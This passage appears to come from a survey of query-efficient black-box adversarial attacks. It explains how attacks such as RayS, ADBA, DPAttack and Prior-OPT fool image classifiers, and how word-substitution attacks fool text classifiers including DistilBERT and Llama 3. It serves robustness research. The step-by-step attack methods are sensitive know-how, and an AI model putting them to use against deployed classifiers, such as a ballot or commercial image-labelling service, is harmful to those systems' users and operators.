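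Zheng and colleagues ran 16 score-based attacks, published up to 2023, in one codebase. *Square Attack* did best among the random-search methods and SignHunter among those that estimate gradients. Attacks that also use gradients from another model did better than both. With perturbations limited to ε = 1/255, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. Most attacks needed more queries per percentage point of success against the newer networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50 or VGG-19.

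### Results from 2025 and 2026

Current work still builds on both approaches. Javeri and colleagues treat NES-type estimators and random search as the standard methods that a defence has to withstand, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes *Square Attack* as needing only a few dozen queries. That figure fits undefended networks and a fairly large ε. *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that the attack may need many queries to produce a high-quality perturbation and may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

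*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) prioritises quality and attacks one pixel at a time. Each of a pixel's three colour values can go up or down by ε, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. The attack queries the victim on all eight and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. It uses a surrogate model to choose the order of the pixels. One pass over a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries. A cap of 20,000 queries allows more than two passes over such an image but less than one over a 64 × 64 image, which has 4,096 pixels.

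At ε = 4/255, GreedyPixel succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with a mean of 1,997 queries, but on only 60% of ImageNet images with a mean of 13,152. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit on ε, the mean fell to 318 queries on CIFAR-10 and 980 on ImageNet, and success on ImageNet rose to 99.9%, but the changes were more visible. MCG, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 4/255 with 745 queries. GreedyPixel's additional 1,250 or so queries mostly made its changes less visible, as its images were several times closer to the originals by a standard measure of perceived difference.

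STROKE, the rectangle-drawing attack of Gupta and colleagues, allows visible changes and limits the area its strokes cover instead of setting an ε. In the first phase, it tries 25 random strokes, keeps the one that most reduces the victim's confidence in the original class, and repeats. Once the strokes reach the area setting, it removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements. The area setting is nominal because the attack checks average coverage over a batch of images, so some images may be covered more than others.

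A tighter area setting can also require more queries. Against ResNet-50, STROKE averaged 796 queries at the 2% setting and 1,469 at 1%, while its success rate fell from 98.4% to 92.8%. Against ViT-B/16, however, the two settings gave almost the same results. The replacement phase helps most when the allowed area is small. In a separate test on ResNet-50, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

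| Attack | Dataset | Victim | Size limit | Query cap | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Square Attack* (2019) | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ε = 0.05, about 13/255 | 10,000 | 100% | 73 |
| GreedyPixel | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | ε = 4/255 | 20,000 | 100% | 1,997 |
| GreedyPixel | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ε = 4/255 | 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| STROKE | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2% of area, no ε | 10,000 | 98.4% | 796 |
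| STROKE | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 2% of area, no ε | 10,000 | 95.2% | 1,131 |

Three of these rows cannot validly be ranked against each other, even though they share a dataset and a type of victim. *Square Attack* could change each value about three times as much as GreedyPixel could, and STROKE could paint a pixel any colour. The 73 is an average over successful attacks only, whereas STROKE's figures count each failure as 10,000 queries. None of the rows can be compared with the 2018 median of 11,550 queries for NES either, because that attack was targeted and allowed up to a million queries.

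Even within the STROKE paper, only some comparisons are sound. Gupta and colleagues copied most of the results for rival attacks from an earlier publication, and reran those attacks under identical conditions only for ResNet-50 at the 2% setting.

Comparing attacks by iteration is no more reliable, because one iteration may take several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares *Square Attack*, which tests one candidate per iteration, with a newer method that tests ten. The newer method made smaller perturbations on 100 images from each of three datasets but succeeded less often on ImageNet. The paper's iteration counts can't show which attack needs fewer queries. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reduces the noise in gradient estimates and reports a 5.92-fold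 speedup over the plain estimator, also measured in iterations, on a small network for handwritten digits.

### Saving queries on text

An attacker can't shift a word by a small ε, so attacks on text classifiers usually replace the words that matter most to the prediction with synonyms until the label changes. To find those words, the standard greedy method deletes each word in turn and queries the victim model to see how far the probability of the correct class drops. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset average 215 words, so this search takes about 215 queries per review before the attacker replaces anything.

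Searching in blocks can save queries on text, as it does on pixels. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes one half of the text and then the other, keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction more, and splits it again. It can reach a single word in a 215-word review with about 16 queries. But against DistilBERT, a small language model that classified the reviews as positive or negative, the full attack averaged 484 queries, compared with 425 for the greedy method. The greedy method's first pass measures the effect of every word, while BinarySelect can miss important words, and it changed 9% of the text instead of 7%.

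*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two. The version of its Hybrid Select method that is most efficient on this task first deletes whole sentences to find the most influential one. If that sentence is longer than 10% of the text, the method splits it into three parts and continues with the most influential part. Once the part is short enough, the method tests its words one by one. This reduced the mean number of queries per successful attack from 425 to 362, with a success rate of 98%, compared with 99% for the greedy method. Leaving out failed attacks matters little here because the success rates are so close.

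The saving over the greedy method is thus about 15%. The paper reports a saving of up to 25.82%, but the example it gives, a fall from 484 to 362 queries, is measured against BinarySelect. The sentence-level method also changed 9% of the words, so some of the saving came from being less precise, as it did with images. There was no saving against Llama 3, a much larger model, where the best sentence-level version averaged 436 queries and the greedy method 430. Belde and colleagues also expected less benefit on short texts, such as the 20-word reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, where testing every word already takes few queries.

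## Saving queries when the model returns only a label

When the model returns only a label, the finite-difference formula from the previous section almost always gives zero, because a small change to the image rarely changes the label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes a loss computed from labels alone as a step function, flat almost everywhere, with jumps at the decision boundary, where the label changes. An attacker can learn from small changes only close to this boundary, so label-only attacks have to find it and then work near it.

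### The distance to the boundary

Let d be a direction in which to change the image x, and let r be how far to go. The boundary distance is

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) ≠ y

and the attack looks for the direction that makes g(d) as small as possible. In a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x + r·d) = t, and g(d) is infinite if the ray never reaches class t. Under the ℓ2 norm, d has length 1, so g(d) is the size of the perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ norm, attackers usually set every entry of d to +1 or −1. The perturbation r·d then changes every value by exactly r, and the attack succeeds once g(d) ≤ ε. Cheng and colleagues chose this formulation because g usually changes gradually as d changes, even though the label does not.

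The victim does not return g(d), so the attacker has to measure it, usually by binary search. Suppose the victim labels x correctly and x + 1·d wrongly. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval in which a boundary must lie, so ten queries narrow it from 1 to 1/1024. At ten queries per direction, an attacker with 1,000 queries can measure g(d) for only 100 directions. If the ray crosses the boundary several times, the search may also find a crossing that is not the nearest.

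### From random walks to ray search

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from random noise that the victim mislabels and never measures g(d). At each step it moves the image in a random direction, keeping the distance to the original constant, and then slightly towards the original. It keeps the move if the victim still returns a wrong label and undoes it otherwise. On ResNet-50 it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, but far fewer to make the perturbation imperceptible.

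Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, traced part of this cost to the rejected moves, which the Boundary Attack throws away. A rejected move also contains information, because it shows where the correctly labelled side lies. HopSkipJump, the attack from the earlier test of unequal query costs, takes a point on the boundary, tests b small random steps u₁, …, u_b from it, and computes

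v = (1/b) Σ φᵢuᵢ

where φᵢ is +1 if the victim mislabels the result and −1 if it does not. The vector v points roughly straight across the boundary into the mislabelled region. The attack moves along v and then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected direction of v approaches the true gradient direction as the test steps shrink, provided that the gradient changes smoothly nearby. Any single estimate is still noisy.

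Cheng and colleagues instead applied finite differences to g itself. Their attack, OPT, estimates the gradient by comparing g(d) with the distance in a slightly different direction, averaging over 20 random changes of direction. Each estimate therefore needs 21 distances, or about 210 queries if each distance takes ten. On ResNet-50, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 3.1 with 237,342 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 3.8 with 260,797.

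*Sign-OPT* (2019) removed most of these binary searches. It queries the model at the current distance g(d) along the slightly different direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in the new direction; otherwise it is further away. One query gives the sign of the change in g, but not its size. The attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) used the same test to discard bad candidates. It searches only directions made of +1 and −1. It flips the signs of a large block of values, queries the new direction at the best distance found so far, and drops it after that one query if the model still classifies the input correctly. Otherwise it runs a binary search to find the new, shorter distance. Once it has tried every block, it moves to smaller ones. Chen and Gu proved that a version that flips one value at a time ends, given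 enough queries, at a direction that no single flip can improve. For a 224 × 224 colour image, however, one round of single flips takes at least 150,528 queries, so the guarantee matters little for attacks with ordinary query budgets.

### ADBA: comparing two directions at one distance

RayS still runs a full binary search for every direction that passes its check. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, observed that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without knowing either distance. It is enough to find one distance at which the victim mislabels one of the two images and not the other. ADBA works as follows:

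1. Start with a direction of all +1 and a best distance r = 1, the full range of a pixel value.
2. Flip one block of signs to get a direction d₁, and flip the neighbouring block instead to get d₂.
3. Query both directions at distance r. If the victim labels both images correctly, discard both directions. If it mislabels only one, keep that direction.
4. If it mislabels both, try a shorter shared distance. If the victim then labels both correctly, try a longer one, and continue until the labels differ or the remaining range is negligible.
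5. Keep the direction with the wrong label, and make the shared distance the new r. Repeat with the next pair of blocks until r ≤ ε or the queries run out.

Suppose that r is 0.40 and that the true distances, which the attacker does not know, are g(d₁) = 0.33 and g(d₂) = 0.22.

| Shared distance | Label along d₁ | Label along d₂ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | wrong | wrong | both distances are at most 0.40 |
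| 0.20 | correct | correct | both distances are above 0.20 |
| 0.30 | correct | wrong | g(d₂) ≤ 0.30 < g(d₁) |

After six queries, ADBA keeps d₂ and sets r to 0.30. RayS would have spent about 20 queries on the same pair, using one check and nine halvings per direction to find each distance to within 0.001. It would also have measured g(d₂) as 0.22, while ADBA establishes only that it is at most 0.30. This precision helps little early in the search, because most distances are still far above ε. ADBA also doesn't check whether d₂ beats the previous best direction, whose true distance may be well below 0.40. When Wang and colleagues added that comparison, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 769 to 843.

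The example halved the range each time, but the midpoint is the best choice only if boundary distances are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Let a be the probability that the victim mislabels a direction at the shared distance. If the two directions are independent, the labels differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = ½, where it equals ½, so the best shared distance is the median of the possible boundary distances. Each test then has an even chance of separating the pair, and the expected number of tests is

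1·½ + 2·¼ + 3·⅛ + … = 2

Each test queries both directions, which gives four queries on average. This calculation leaves out the initial check at r.

To avoid using queries to find the median, Wang and colleagues measured exact distances on 100 ImageNet images in advance and fitted a curve to them. Most distances were near the top of the range, and the median of the fitted curve is about 73% of the way from 0 to r. In the example, the second test would move from 0.20 to about 0.29 and separate the two directions after four queries in total.

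The independence assumption is doubtful, since d₁ and d₂ have the same signs everywhere except in two blocks. Wang and colleagues' evidence that the two distances follow the same distribution is also weak. They took a p-value below 0.000001 from a standard statistical test as a sign of agreement, but a value that small normally indicates a difference. The median rule still worked in practice. Across six ImageNet classifiers, it cut the average number of queries per pair from 4.3–4.8 to 3.4–3.9, counting the pairs that ADBA discards after two queries. Total queries fell by only 6% to 20%, because the attack had to try more pairs.

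Against ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, ADBA with the median rule succeeded on 99.3% of images and averaged 686 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8% and averaged 1,244. At a budget of 1,000, ADBA succeeded on roughly 90% of images and RayS on about 80%, while HopSkipJump, OPT and Sign-OPT all succeeded on less than 30%.

A faster search does not always fool more images. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that decides whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. At ε = 16/255, the label-only attacks ADBA and RayS reduced its accuracy to 49.4% and 49.8%, and *Square Attack*, which uses the model's scores, reduced it to 50.0%. The label-only attacks therefore matched a score-based attack on this two-class task, although these figures don't show how many queries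 each attack needed.

### ARS-OPT: adding momentum

ADBA uses fewer queries for each comparison, while Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, try to make more progress with each step. Their attack, ARS-OPT, minimises ℓ2 distance and adds Nesterov momentum to Sign-OPT's method of estimating the gradient of g. Nesterov momentum is a standard technique that uses the accumulated effect of earlier steps to choose where to measure the next gradient.

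The attack keeps a current direction θ and a second vector m, which stores the momentum. In each iteration it does the following:

1. Mix the two into a lookahead direction, θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Test b random, mutually perpendicular changes to θ̃ with one query each. Add up the changes, with a plus sign where the boundary moves away and a minus sign where it comes nearer, to get a vector v.
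3. Measure how fast g changes along v, using binary search, and multiply v by this slope to estimate the gradient.
4. Take a step from θ̃ against the estimate to get the new θ, and update m with a scaled-up version of the same estimate.

The scaling corrects for how little of the gradient v captures. For an image with D values, the estimate in step 3 equals, on average, the true gradient times

[1 + (2/π)(b − 1)] / D

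For a 299 × 299 colour image and b = 200, this fraction is about 1/2,100. Dividing by it makes the estimate correct on average, which the convergence proof requires, but leaves it just as noisy.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the attack, the expected gap between g and its minimum after T iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Their bound for Sign-OPT shrinks only as ln(T)/T. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex (curving upwards like a bowl), which no useful g can satisfy exactly. Making θ longer does not change the ray, so g depends only on direction and stays bounded along any straight line, and a convex function that is bounded along a whole line is constant there. The bound is also stated in iterations, not queries. With b = 200, a budget of 10,000 queries allows fewer than 50 iterations, and the tiny fraction above also appears in the bound, so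 the 1/T² rate is little help in predicting how attacks of that length perform.

The experiments are better evidence. The table gives the ℓ2 distance that remained after a fixed number of queries, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The ARS-OPT-S version draws its random changes from a 56 × 56 pixel grid, which leaves 9,408 values to search. Swin is a transformer, a newer type of network than Inception-v4.

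| Victim and goal | Queries | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 2,000 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 25.0 |
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Swin, untargeted | 2,000 | 53.4 | 41.9 | 23.0 |
| Swin, untargeted | 10,000 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Swin, targeted | 2,000 | 44.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Swin, targeted | 20,000 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

Xu and colleagues count an attack on Swin as successful when the distance is below about 12.3, so the average distance at 2,000 queries is far too high in every column. Momentum alone did not help in the untargeted test against Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. It helped most in long targeted attacks. Against CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ARS-OPT raised the untargeted success rate from 15.2% to 16.2% at 2,000 queries and from 19.4% to 30.7% at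 10,000.

Searching fewer dimensions made a larger difference at small budgets, as it does when the model returns scores. At 2,000 queries against Inception-v4, an older attack called CGBA-H, which looks for the boundary along a semicircle, reached a distance of 15.1, smaller than all three methods in the table. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves this semicircular search into a compressed representation of the image. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a surrogate can also guide ray search.

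### DPAttack: starting closer to the boundary

RayS and ADBA both start from a direction of all +1, which brightens the whole image whatever its content. DPAttack, introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), builds a better starting direction from the image itself. It divides the image into small blocks and uses a discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, adds random noise with the same variance, and converts the result back to pixels. The sign of the change at each pixel value gives the starting direction.

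Constructing this direction takes no queries, but choosing the block size for each image takes about 15 on standard models. On ResNet-50, the direction's average boundary distance was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction, so many images began close to the limit of 0.05.

DPAttack then flips the signs of whole runs or groups of runs, comparing them in pairs much as ADBA does. A run is a stretch of neighbouring values that share a sign in the starting pattern. Equal blocks can cut across runs and combine helpful flips with harmful ones, which cancel out. Using runs reduces the number of units to flip in an ImageNet picture from roughly 150,000 to between about 6,000 and 20,000.

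Liu and colleagues support both parts with theorems. They measure progress by agreement with the signs of the true gradient, since a perturbation with those signs raises the loss fastest for small steps under an ℓ∞ limit. Their bound implies that an attacker picking sign directions at random would need about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of a cosine similarity of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. They prove that, on average, DPAttack's starting direction matches the gradient's signs on more than half of the values. The proof assumes that the added noise correlates with a simplified random model of the gradient, and that this model is close enough to the real gradient.

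The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared the variation in clean images with the victim's sensitivity to noise across different patterns. For the brightness channel, which affected the models most, the correlation was 0.81 on the transformer ViT-B/32 but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The start still worked well on ResNet-50, so the theorem may not explain its success.

Liu and colleagues prove that, after any number of queries, flipping runs during the search gives at least as much expected agreement with the gradient as flipping equal blocks. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs come in coherent patches and that the starting point already agrees with them slightly. Another theorem compares the number of search steps needed to recover all the signs. For a patch of B values, equal blocks need at least on the order of log₂(D/B) steps, while runs need at most on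 the order of the number of runs that overlap the patch. For the strongest 2% of gradient values, they report about 16 or 17 steps with equal blocks and 1 with runs. The figure of 1 is weak support for the theorem, because on convolutional networks these patches averaged only about one value, and a single value always lies in exactly one run. Flipping that run also flips neighbouring values, whose gradients may have other signs.

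The gains are clearest at very small budgets. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images against ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, using the version of DPAttack that sets its block size automatically.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

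With a budget of 5,000 queries, the attacks succeeded at about the same rate, but DPAttack needed a median of 39 queries and ADBA 102. DPAttack's advantage is smaller against models trained to resist attacks. On one such ImageNet model, with a budget of 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images and ADBA on 45.0%. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, DPAttack succeeded on every test image at ε = 0.05 with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%.

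### Reaching a chosen class

All the ADBA and DPAttack results above are for untargeted attacks, where most directions eventually lead to some wrong label. A targeted attacker may spend many queries before finding any direction that reaches the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a direction does so. They took the difference between the original image and another image, kept only its signs, and checked 200 points along the resulting ray. On ImageNet, the ray reached the target class 10.1% of the time when the other image belonged to that class and 0.5% of the time when it did not.

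GuidedRay therefore starts from one or more images of the target class and produces varied versions of them, because near-identical candidates tend to fail together. It tests each direction with a single query, and once one reaches the target class, it uses RayS's block-flipping search to shorten the distance. At every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries, it had a higher success rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than the five other label-only attacks tested.

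## Using a surrogate model to save victim queries

The attacks described so far learn about the victim only by querying it. An attacker who also holds a surrogate can get some of the same information from the surrogate, because models trained for similar tasks tend to make mistakes in similar places. There are three ways to use it:

- Direct transfer: build the whole perturbation on the surrogate and send the finished image to the victim.
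- A starting point: begin a query attack from the surrogate's perturbation, and let the victim's answers correct it.
- A prior: run a query attack and use the surrogate at every step to choose which queries to make.

### Direct transfer with no victim queries

Transfer tends to work best when the surrogate and the victim learned from the same data, which an outsider rarely has. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, use CLIP, the public model that matches images with text, and need only the names of the victim's classes. Their method, UnivIntruder, looks for a single perturbation that pushes any image towards one chosen class. It repeats four steps:

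1. Add the current perturbation to 64 public images, then randomly rotate, shift, rescale, flip and partly cover them.
2. Use CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, before and after these changes. The difference between the two lists gives the direction in which the image moved.
3. Compare this direction with the direction from the name of the image's real class to the name of the target class, and with the directions to the names of the other classes.
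4. Adjust the perturbation to favour the target class over the others, and clip it to within ε.

After 5,000 rounds at ε = 32/255, the perturbation made ImageNet classifiers label an average of 67% of images as the target class, "hen". People could usually see the perturbation at this ε. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 96.3% at ε = 32/255 to 71.1% at ε = 16/255.

The random changes in step 1 contributed most. Without them, success against ResNet classifiers on ImageNet fell from 77.6% to 2.4%. Existing transfer attacks worked poorly with CLIP as the surrogate. Three of them averaged 9% to 28% success on ImageNet with CLIP, compared with 41% to 67% with a ResNet-50 trained on the same dataset.

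### A surrogate as the starting point

If a transferred image fails, direct transfer offers no way to improve it. Xu, Dai and colleagues therefore also used their perturbation as the starting point for the Sign Flip Attack, a label-only method that randomly flips the signs of a few entries in the perturbation. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, this starting point reduced the mean number of victim queries by 78%, from 10,522 to 2,350.

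Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so with an overall mean of 2,350, the other half must have averaged about 4,700. The CLIP perturbation had probably already succeeded or come very close on the first half, while the rest still required a long search. The mean therefore doesn't show that an attacker limited to 100 queries per image would gain a great deal on some images and little on others.

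### A surrogate as a prior: P-BO

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) presents P-RGF, an early attack that guides the whole search by mixing the surrogate's gradient into an estimate made from random directions. According to *Back in Black*, P-RGF first uses some victim queries to estimate the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's.

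A gradient describes the loss only near one image, but the surrogate can predict the loss of any image within ε. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses these wider predictions in P-BO, an attack on victims that return scores. P-BO builds on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a function's maximum using few measurements.

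Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every candidate image x a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The model assumes that similar images have similar losses, so each query also improves the predictions for images near the one tested. The attacker queries the candidate with the highest μ(x) + βσ(x), where β sets how much to favour uncertain candidates, then updates the model and repeats. In earlier attacks of this kind, the predicted loss started at zero everywhere. P-BO instead starts from the surrogate's loss L′:

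μ(x) = λL′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′)

Here y lists the losses measured on the victim so far, and y′ lists the surrogate's losses for the same images. The vector k(x) holds the assumed correlations between x and those images, the matrix K holds the correlations among the images, and λ is the weight given to the surrogate. The formula corrects the surrogate's prediction using its errors on similar images.

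Suppose λ = 1 and the attacker has queried the victim with one image. The surrogate predicted a loss of 1.5 for that image, and the victim's loss was 1.1. A new candidate image has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and its loss on the surrogate is 2.0. The corrected prediction is 2.0 + 0.8 × (1.1 − 1.5) = 1.68. Without the surrogate, the prediction would be 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a budget of 1,000 queries, P-BO succeeded on every image and averaged 14 to 19 queries, depending on the victim. Plain Bayesian optimisation averaged 81 to 93, and P-RGF 49 to 76. The median for P-BO was 11. Its first ten queries are random images that give its model initial data, so at least half of the attacks had succeeded by the first query that the surrogate helped to choose. Much of P-BO's speed on this dataset therefore comes from transfer, and the later corrections matter mainly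 for the harder images.

### When the surrogate is a poor match

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-152 surrogate, the same method at full weight did worse than using no surrogate. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average number of queries, counting each failure as the full budget of 1,000. These averages were calculated from the published success rates and mean query counts for successful attacks.

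| Victim | Plain Bayesian optimisation | P-BO with λ = 1 | P-BO with adjustable λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 89.2%, 259 | 60.8%, 505 | 91.4%, 191 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8%, 152 | 78.7%, 320 | 98.7%, 107 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.5%, 395 | 43.9%, 659 | 83.6%, 322 |

A poor surrogate predicts high losses for images that barely affect the victim, so the attacker wastes queries on them until the victim's responses correct the predictions. Cheng, Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the search falls short of the best possible loss. For plain Bayesian optimisation, the bound is proportional to ‖L‖, a measure of how large and how uneven the victim's loss L is. For P-BO with λ = 1, it is proportional to ‖L − L′‖, the same measure applied to the difference between the victim's loss and the surrogate's loss L′.

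To see how good a surrogate has to be, suppose that L and L′ have the same size under this measure, and let c be their cosine similarity, which works for functions as it does for lists of numbers. Then

‖L − L′‖² = 2(1 − c)‖L‖²

The surrogate improves the bound only if c is above ½. A surrogate with c = 0.3, which does contain some useful information, makes the bound worse, and one with c = 0 doubles the squared size. Changing the weight removes this problem. With λ = c, its best value in this case,

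‖L − λL′‖² = (1 − c²)‖L‖²

which is never larger than ‖L‖². If the surrogate is useless, the best λ is 0 and P-BO becomes plain Bayesian optimisation.

The attacker does not know c, so P-BO estimates λ after each query by choosing the value that makes the victim's losses so far most probable under the Gaussian process. The estimate can be rough after only a few queries. By the fifth iteration, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. These values are on either side of ½, which fits the finding that full weight worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on ImageNet. On ImageNet, λ was lowest for ViT-B/16, a transformer that differs more from the convolutional surrogate than the other victims do.

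The surrogate also helps less when the attacker searches fewer dimensions. Against Inception-v3, a coarser search space reduced the average for plain Bayesian optimisation from 259 to 157 queries, counted as in the table, and P-BO reduced it to 133. The surrogate therefore saved 24 queries in the smaller space, compared with 68 in the full one.

For victims trained to resist attacks, Cheng, Miao and colleagues had to use surrogates with similar training, because ordinary models help little against such victims. With these surrogates, P-BO succeeded on 27% to 36% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 20% to 26% for plain Bayesian optimisation.

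### Prior-guided ray search

When the victim returns only labels, the attacker can't compare the victim's losses with the surrogate's. Ma and colleagues instead use the surrogate to improve Sign-OPT's estimate of the gradient of g(d), the distance from the input to the victim's decision boundary in direction d.

The surrogate has a boundary distance too, but a binary search produces it, and the attacker cannot differentiate a binary search. Ma and colleagues find the surrogate's boundary along d, hold that distance fixed, and ask how a small change of direction would alter the surrogate's margin there. They prove that the gradient of this margin is proportional to the gradient they need. Their main attack, Prior-OPT, then works as follows:

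1. Compute this gradient on the surrogate and scale it to length 1, giving a direction p. This takes no victim queries.
2. Draw random directions perpendicular to p and to one another. Test each with one victim query, as Sign-OPT does, and combine the results into a single direction v.
3. Use binary searches on the victim to measure how fast g changes along p and along v.
4. Multiply each direction by its measured slope and add the two to estimate the gradient.

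The third step limits the damage from a poor surrogate. If p is irrelevant to the victim, its slope is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate.

A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, tests p with one query and gives it the same weight as each random direction. This avoids the binary searches but makes poor use of a good surrogate. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions, even a perfect p would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of only 1/√200, or about 0.07, to the true gradient. Sign-OPT with 200 random directions reaches about 0.20.

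For Prior-OPT, let α be the cosine similarity between p and the victim's true gradient, D the number of values in the image, and b the number of directions including p. The expected squared similarity of the estimate is

α² + (1 − α²) · [1 + (2/π)(b − 2)] / (D − 1)

For a 224 × 224 colour image with b = 200 and α = 0.1, the square root of this is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for Sign-OPT. Even a surrogate direction almost perpendicular to the right one can therefore more than triple the accuracy of the estimate, because random directions are so inaccurate in this many dimensions.

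The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance left on 1,000 ImageNet images in untargeted attacks.

| Victim | Victim queries | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | Prior-OPT, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 2,000 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 10,000 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| ViT | 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| ViT | 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

For Inception-v4, the first surrogate was a related convolutional network, and Prior-OPT got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries (a distance of 5.7) than Sign-OPT did in 10,000. For ViT, the first surrogate was ResNet-50, which helped little at 2,000 queries and made the attack slightly worse by 10,000. Measuring the slope therefore limits the harm a surrogate can do but does not remove it, and the measurement itself uses queries. Adding ConViT, a transformer, as a second surrogate clearly improved the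 attack on ViT.

More surrogates continued to help against Swin, another transformer, where the distance at 2,000 queries fell from 39.4 with one surrogate to 12.1 with five. Using more than three surrogates gave almost no further gain against ResNet-101.

An attack can also achieve such improvements without a surrogate. Against Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate was ahead of ARS-OPT-S, which uses none, at 2,000 queries, but no longer by 10,000. The two papers report the same distances for Sign-OPT on this victim, so the comparison is probably fair.

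Ma and colleagues also tried starting the ray search from an image made by running PGD on the surrogate. Against Inception-v4, this cut Prior-OPT's distance at 1,000 queries from 49.3 to 22.9. At 10,000 queries, however, the distance was 4.5 with the PGD start and 4.0 with a random start, so the PGD start may be slightly worse when the query budget is large.

Prior-OPT was less reliable in targeted attacks. At 20,000 queries against Inception-v4, its distance was 19.8, larger than the 16.3 for Sign-OPT and 11.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT. One difficulty is that a ray reaching the target class on the victim may reach a different class on the surrogate, or none, so the attack has to choose a substitute target before it can compute p.

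### PriSM: two kinds of surrogate information

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) compares using a surrogate to provide an attack's starting point with using it to guide the attack. The first attack, TGEA, uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects from a population of candidate images. It evolves the population on the surrogate first, so the candidates reflect the surrogate's decision boundary before the attack queries the victim. The second, SGSA, uses saliency maps from the surrogate to choose where *Square Attack* places its squares. These maps mark, at several scales, the parts of an image that most affect the output.

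Across handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both attacks needed 30% to 60% fewer victim queries than baselines without a surrogate. SGSA used fewer queries than TGEA, but TGEA succeeded more often. Ntais and Avgerinos attribute this difference to SGSA improving one image locally while TGEA explores more widely.

### What replaces the victim queries

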